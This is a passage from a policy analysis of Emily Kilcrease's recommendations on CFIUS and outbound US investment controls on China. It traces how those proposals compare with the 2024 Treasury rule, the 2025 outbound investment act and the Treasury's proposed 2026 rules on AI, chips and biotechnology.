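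Kilcrease wanted to free CFIUS to take on new cases by reducing its other work, most clearly on personal data. With no comprehensive national law on data privacy or security, CFIUS was using mitigation agreements to protect Americans' data, but only at companies with foreign investors. TikTok's Chinese ownership worried officials, yet no law stopped its American competitors from selling similar data abroad. Kilcrease wanted Congress to give people more control over their data and to regulate bulk transfers to foreign adversaries.

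CFIUS was also spending time on allied investors with ties to China. If a European company with large Chinese operations buys a sensitive American firm, the firm's technology might leak to China. Kilcrease suspected that such cases helped explain why the number of mitigation agreements hit a record while Chinese investment was falling. She wanted the Treasury and the State Department to help allies strengthen their own screening, so that CFIUS could rely on it. She also wanted CFIUS to report to Congress on whether its reviews were discouraging investment from friendly countries.

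Finally, she proposed a larger role for the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which already advised on the most complex cases. The office would examine more mitigation agreements to check that they dealt with risks from the investment itself. This would guard against "mission creep" but add a step to a process she thought was already too slow.

### New data rules and the America First Investment Policy

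Congress addressed part of the data problem in April 2024 with the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which bars data brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive personal data to China and other adversary countries, or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 goes further by prohibiting some bulk data transactions with China and setting security requirements for others, including investments that would give a Chinese investor access to the data.

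Together, the two measures do much of what Kilcrease wanted on data security. A company now has to protect bulk data from Chinese buyers even if it has no foreign investor, which gives CFIUS less reason to write its own rules deal by deal. Neither gives Americans the general control over their data that she wanted from a privacy law.

The gap around AI start-ups proved harder to close. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed AI models to the Commerce Control List. Weights are the numerical values that a model learns in training. Developers of those models would probably have counted as critical technology businesses, with no change to FIRRMA. But the rule left out openly released models and those trained with less computing power, so it would have missed most start-ups. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the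 rule.

President Trump had set out a different approach that February in a memorandum, the America First Investment Policy. He promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries and tighter limits on Chinese investment in strategic sectors, including technology. He also called for working with Congress to broaden the range of emerging technologies that CFIUS can address and to restrict adversaries' access to American AI talent and operations. This was close to Kilcrease's aim, but a president cannot change the definition in FIRRMA by memorandum.

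By July 2025, Congress had not added the category Kilcrease proposed. That month the House passed a CFIUS bill to give the agriculture secretary a permanent place in reviews of farm-related deals. The Treasury was planning a fast-track process for trusted investors. The February memorandum had also called for mitigation agreements with specific, time-limited conditions instead of open-ended ones. Both changes could ease some of the pressure on allied investors that concerned Kilcrease.

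Her legal check would do little to prevent another form of mission creep discussed at the July hearing. Beatty accused Trump of ignoring CFIUS recommendations and using investment cases, including TikTok and the Japanese purchase of U.S. Steel, as leverage in trade talks. Bauerle Danzman replied that national security "is not a bargaining chip", according to the House Committee on Financial Services. The Office of Legal Counsel can question whether a mitigation agreement is lawful, but it works for the president's administration and would be poorly placed to stop a president from trading a security concern for a better tariff deal.

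## US investment in China: from proposals to a statute

CFIUS has no power over US investment in China. Kilcrease wanted Congress to pass a law that banned investment in a few Chinese technologies and required investors to report other sensitive deals. Congress passed such a law in December 2025, and the Treasury has since proposed rules under it that go well beyond what she recommended.

### The case for targeting smart money

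The October 2022 controls stopped American companies from exporting the most advanced chips to China. But as Kilcrease told the Commission in April 2023, an American investor could still legally fund a Chinese company to make a comparable chip.

Banning all American investment in China would have closed this gap, but Kilcrease thought it would achieve little because China has plenty of other sources of money. In 2021 China took in $181 billion of foreign direct investment, while new direct investment from the United States was under $3 billion. A Chinese chip company that lost its American funding could probably replace the money, but it would have more trouble replacing the expertise that some investors bring.

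She therefore wanted controls to focus on that kind of investment in the technologies most important to security. Broader rules would also have restricted a lot of ordinary business. She cited an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that some proposals could cover 43 percent of American investment flows into China.

Kilcrease developed this approach with Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political economist at Indiana University. Their 2022 paper, *Sand in the Silicon*, set out five principles. Controls should target the riskiest deals, be clear enough for investors to apply on their own, complement existing tools without duplicating them, and require no more than officials can administer. They should also help the United States persuade allies to adopt similar rules.

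One objection to restricting this investment is that American investors learn about the companies they fund. At the January 2024 House hearing, Representative Jim Himes asked the witnesses whether they would rather see a Chinese quantum computing firm take money from an American, who would get a board seat and inside information, or from a "shady Belarusian angel investor". All of them, including Kilcrease, chose the American, according to *Better Investment Barriers* (2024), a summary by the securities industry group SIFMA.

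That answer is awkward for anyone who favours a ban, since a ban could produce the second outcome. But the American's knowledge helps the government only if the government gets it. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, argued in written testimony for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024) that private investors would not share what they learned with officials unless the law compelled them.

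### The program Kilcrease proposed

Kilcrease set out her fullest plan in her May 2024 testimony, which CNAS published. It would require investors to notify the government of deals with Chinese companies whose products, if those products were American, would need a licence for export to China. Officials knew little about such deals, especially in start-ups, which disclose less than listed companies.

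Under Kilcrease's proposal, investors would at first report both passive investments and smart money, so that officials could see what investments were being made before narrowing the requirement. This put her closer to the Commission's later recommendation than her emphasis on smart money suggests.

Kilcrease thought officials already knew enough to ban outright any investment in Chinese companies that developed or made items under the US arms embargo, advanced chips and the tools to make them, or frontier AI systems. For AI, she wanted to set the limit by the computing power used to train a system, which is easier to measure than its possible uses. Congress could later consider quantum technology, hypersonic weapons and supercomputing.

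Kilcrease leaned towards applying the bans only to new deals, as FIRRMA had done. Undoing old deals would punish investors who had obeyed the law at the time and would probably lead to lawsuits. Representative Joyce Beatty wanted Congress to have officials review existing investments and potentially unwind them.

Kilcrease also wanted to expand the Treasury's non-SDN CMIC program. The program bars Americans from trading the public securities of Chinese military-linked companies on its list, but it does not stop a venture fund from investing in one privately. Her plan would extend it to every kind of investment and let the Treasury add companies to the list for developing high-risk technologies.

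She wanted a new Treasury office to run all this because the department already tracked international money flows for its sanctions work. She wanted to keep the office separate from CFIUS, which was struggling with its existing cases.

### Kilcrease changes her mind about screening

In April 2023 Kilcrease wanted the program to eventually review deals one by one. It would start with notifications and a few bans. As officials gained experience, it would require investors in any part of the Chinese chip sector to submit their deals for approval, and officials would have the same options as CFIUS in reviewing them.

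By May 2024 she was calling this kind of screening "cumbersome and unnecessary". At the hearing she started to call her proposal an "outbound screen", then corrected herself and said it was "specifically not a screen". She said officials would never approve certain deals, so it was quicker to ban them in advance. For example, a rule could bar investment in any Chinese company making chips more advanced than 14 nanometres.

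The earlier plan had already suggested that officials presume they would refuse any investment in a company making chips at that level. There was little reason to review each deal if they were going to refuse almost all of them.

Under fixed rules, officials cannot approve a useful deal with conditions, and investors can arrange deals to fall just outside the limits. But a screening office would have needed many more staff, and the difficulties at CFIUS suggested that it would be slow.

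Scissors thought critics were too hard on the CFIUS model. He told the Commission that CFIUS had worked well and that an outbound version would be simpler because it would not have to deal with land or personal data. His own first choice, however, was also a ban on investment in a short list of sectors.

### The dispute over sanctions

The House was divided over whether to restrict technologies or named companies. The chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, Michael McCaul, and its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, had a bill to restrict investment by sector. Representative Andy Barr, a Republican on the Financial Services Committee, wanted to impose full blocking sanctions on Chinese companies already on various government lists.

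Thomas Feddo, who had run CFIUS at the Treasury and spent seven years in the department's sanctions office, supported Barr's approach at the January 2024 hearing. In *Statement of the Honorable Thomas P. Feddo* (2024), he argued that a new investment program would need new staff, definitions and procedures, whereas the sanctions office could start quickly with rules that banks and companies already understood. Violators would face penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction, even if they had not meant to break the law.

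Feddo also saw a weakness in rules that apply only to investors. Consultants sell much of the same management advice that makes investment "smart". An investment ban alone would not stop a Chinese chip company from hiring those consultants, but sanctions would.

Kilcrease told the subcommittee that lists of companies were useful but reactive, because by the time officials find a company, study it and make a case against it, it may already have received the money and advice. This is especially difficult with start-ups, which officials may not know exist. In May she added that a listed company can carry on through subsidiaries and shell companies. McCaul likewise said that the Chinese Communist Party could manipulate an approach based on named companies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Questions Witnesses at Hearing*.

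Feddo replied that rules for whole sectors would also be reactive because technology moves so fast. He was right that any list of technologies needs updating, but a rule based on a technical threshold, unlike a sanctions list, can apply to a company on the day it is founded.

Kilcrease also objected to the strength of full blocking sanctions, which cut a company off from the dollar as well as from American investors. She argued that allies were very unlikely to copy them, and that using them now would give China more reason to build a payment system that did not need dollars. CNAS research on a possible conflict had found that American economic leverage over China was modest overall and strongest in finance, and she wanted to save that leverage for a crisis.

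The two sides were closer than they appeared at the hearing. Kilcrease said the competing bills were "not mutually exclusive", according to SIFMA's summary. In a written statement, Feddo listed a ban on investing in companies that develop export-controlled technologies as one way to design the sanctions, and suggested that combining methods would probably be most effective.

### Scissors on passive money

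Scissors agreed with Kilcrease that Congress should target technologies. He opposed any list of companies, because the Chinese state could move assets from a sanctioned company to another. But he told the commissioners she was "completely wrong" to give passive investment a low priority.

American holdings of Chinese and Hong Kong securities rose from $516 billion in 2016 to $1.4 trillion in 2020, then fell to $910 billion in 2022. Direct investment in mainland China stood at $126 billion at the end of that year. Scissors argued that China was too indebted to fund everything it wanted, so American money paid for projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded. He also said American fund managers boasted of finding promising Chinese companies that local investors had missed.

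These figures don't show how much money reached sensitive companies, because the government published no breakdown by industry. And when an American buys existing shares from another investor, the company gets none of the money. Scissors said market movements could not explain the changes because Shanghai's main share index had moved much less. But many of the Chinese companies best known to American investors, including Alibaba, trade in New York and Hong Kong, so the Shanghai index is a poor guide to the value of American holdings.

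Kilcrease replied that the government could not do everything at once and should start with deals that brought expertise as well as money. She added that the United States would probably act alone at first, and that passive money was the easiest kind for foreign investors to replace. Both witnesses wanted much better data, which could have settled some of their disagreement.

They also differed over which department should be in charge. Scissors accused the Treasury of stalling under both Trump and Biden, and wanted the Defense Department to take the lead if the rules covered more than direct investment. Kilcrease preferred the Treasury for its financial intelligence.

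### The executive order and the 2024 rule

In August 2023, before Congress could agree on a law, President Biden issued Executive Order 14105, which directed the Treasury to ban some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI and to require notification of others. Kilcrease said the order generally matched her recommendations, but she still wanted a law because a later president could rescind the order.

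Kilcrease's main criticism was of the planned AI ban, which would have applied only to software intended exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. A company that sold the same image-recognition system to the army and to shopping centres would not have been covered. Since most AI has civilian uses, she expected the ban to cover almost nothing. She wanted a test that allowed for mixed uses, along with a separate ban based on computing power.

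Feddo criticised the same part of the plan from the investor's side. The Treasury had said in its notice that it might also cover systems used "primarily" for those purposes. He doubted that an American investor could find out what a Chinese company's software was mainly used for.

The Treasury's final rule, issued in October 2024, addressed much of Kilcrease's criticism. It bans investment in a company developing an AI system "designed to be exclusively used for" military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes, or one that the company "intends to be used for" any of them. The second test would cover the image-recognition company if it intended to supply the army, although an investor might still struggle to discover that intention.

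The rule also bans investment in developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whatever the system's purpose. The limit is 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Investors have to notify the Treasury of investments in developers of other systems trained with more than 10²³ operations. These limits are clear, but they will cover fewer capable systems if developers learn to train them with less computing power.

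Kilcrease also complained that the order did not define the "intangible benefits" that distinguish smart money from passive investment, and that it did not ban investing in named companies. The final rule partly dealt with the first problem by exempting publicly traded securities and some small stakes in investment funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). The rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

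### What Congress enacted

In December 2025 Congress put the program into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes it as the first law to set up a specific program restricting outbound investment. The law extends the rules beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

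| Subject | What Kilcrease recommended | What the act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Bans covering arms-embargoed items, advanced chips and frontier AI, with quantum, hypersonics and supercomputing to consider | Coverage of chips, AI, quantum, supercomputing and hypersonics; the Treasury sets the technical limits and can add technologies |
| Notification | Reports on deals involving export-controlled technologies, including passive investments at first | Reports within 30 days of completing a deal, with exemptions for many passive investments |
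| Named entities | A CMIC program that covers all investments and more companies | An optional public database of companies covered by the rules, and a yearly assessment of Chinese companies on other government lists |
| Sanctions powers | Restraint in using full blocking sanctions | Optional sanctions on certain companies with ties to China |
| Allies | Rules aligned with those of key partners | A duty to coordinate with other countries and encourage similar programs |
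| Resources | Money and staff to match the work | Authority to spend up to $150 million |
| Evaluation | Regular, independent evaluation | Yearly reports to Congress on enforcement and other matters, starting by June 2027 |

The basic design is close to Kilcrease's. The Treasury is in charge, the most sensitive investments can be banned, others have to be reported, and nobody reviews deals one by one.

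The act also gave Barr's side some of what it wanted. It allows but does not require the president to use emergency economic powers against companies with significant operations in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Those powers are the usual legal basis for full blocking sanctions, so the act leaves it to the president whether to exercise the restraint Kilcrease wanted.

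Her recommendation on allies had become milder. In testimony CNAS published in January 2024, she asked Congress to "require" alignment with key partners, but by May she was asking it to "encourage" alignment. The later wording was more realistic, because Congress can tell American officials to negotiate but cannot make other governments agree.

The act does less for resources and evaluation. It authorises up to $150 million, but the Treasury had requested less than $10 million and authority to hire seven people, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The yearly reports to Congress will describe what the government has done, but they are not the independent evaluation that Kilcrease wanted.

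The act's provisions also last only seven years, so Congress will have to renew the program to keep it. A statute is still harder to undo than an executive order.

### The Treasury's proposed rules

The Treasury published proposed rules on 22 October 2026 and gave the public until 7 December to comment. It must issue final rules by 13 March 2027, and the existing ones stay in force in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*.

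WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explained that the proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. Tests based on purpose and computing power would no longer decide whether an AI investment was banned. The Treasury uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", but the ban would not be limited to especially powerful systems.

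This would be easier to apply than the 2024 rule, because an investor would not have to find out what a system was for or how much computing power went into it. It would also cover many companies with no obvious connection to security, such as a start-up using AI to monitor crops. Kilcrease had told the Commission that controls on anything beyond frontier AI should be "much more specific" about what they covered.

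The Treasury also added biotechnology, which neither the act's list nor Kilcrease's proposed bans included. The Treasury's proposed ban covers companies that use biological systems to make medicines or biofuels, as well as developers of brain-computer interfaces. Scissors had told the Commission in 2024 that biotechnology was the area he had missed earlier, though he did not yet know which parts to restrict.

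If a company is on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of Chinese military companies, the proposal would ban investments in it that would otherwise only have to be reported. This comes close to the ban Kilcrease wanted to add to the executive order, but it uses a different list. According to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), the rules would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, including purchases of shares. Most of the investment that worried Scissors could therefore continue.

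Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* called the bans "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that had generally taken a relaxed approach to technology controls. The administration was also willing to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so a Chinese AI company could be allowed to buy American chips but not to take American venture capital. One possible defence is the argument about smart money, since an investor can provide help that a chip seller does not. Still, it is hard to see why a small investment in a harmless AI company would be more dangerous than a large shipment of advanced chips.

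Experience so far gives little guidance on how much a wider ban would achieve. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The low number could mean that few Americans were still making such investments, that the rules deterred them, or that some failed to report. The Treasury said it was monitoring deals that investors might have made illegally or failed to report.

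### Influence and resemblance

Some of the ideas in Kilcrease's plan came from elsewhere, as she acknowledged, so its match with the law does not show that she shaped the law. She credited the executive order with identifying quantum technology as a target, and the McCaul-Meeks bill with identifying hypersonics and high-performance computing. Congress had considered outbound controls during the 2018 FIRRMA debate, and the Commission had recommended outbound screening in 2021, a year before she first testified to it.

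There is better evidence that people involved in the debate used Kilcrease's work. Bauerle Danzman told a hearing that much of her testimony drew directly on the paper she had written with Kilcrease. The Atlantic Council, which co-published the paper, also published Bauerle Danzman's statement. In May 2024 Commissioner Leland Miller quoted Kilcrease's phrase about "cumbersome and unnecessary" screening and asked her about the "exclusive use" test for AI.

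The Commission's 2024 report recommended bans by sector as well as the dedicated outbound office. Scissors had supported such bans at the hearing where Kilcrease testified, so the call for bans can't be credited to her alone.

The AI thresholds in the 2024 rule have a similar history. CNAS researchers sent the Treasury comments on using computing power to define the controls, and the final rule adopted that method. But theirs was one of more than 60 substantive responses, and Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used computing thresholds.
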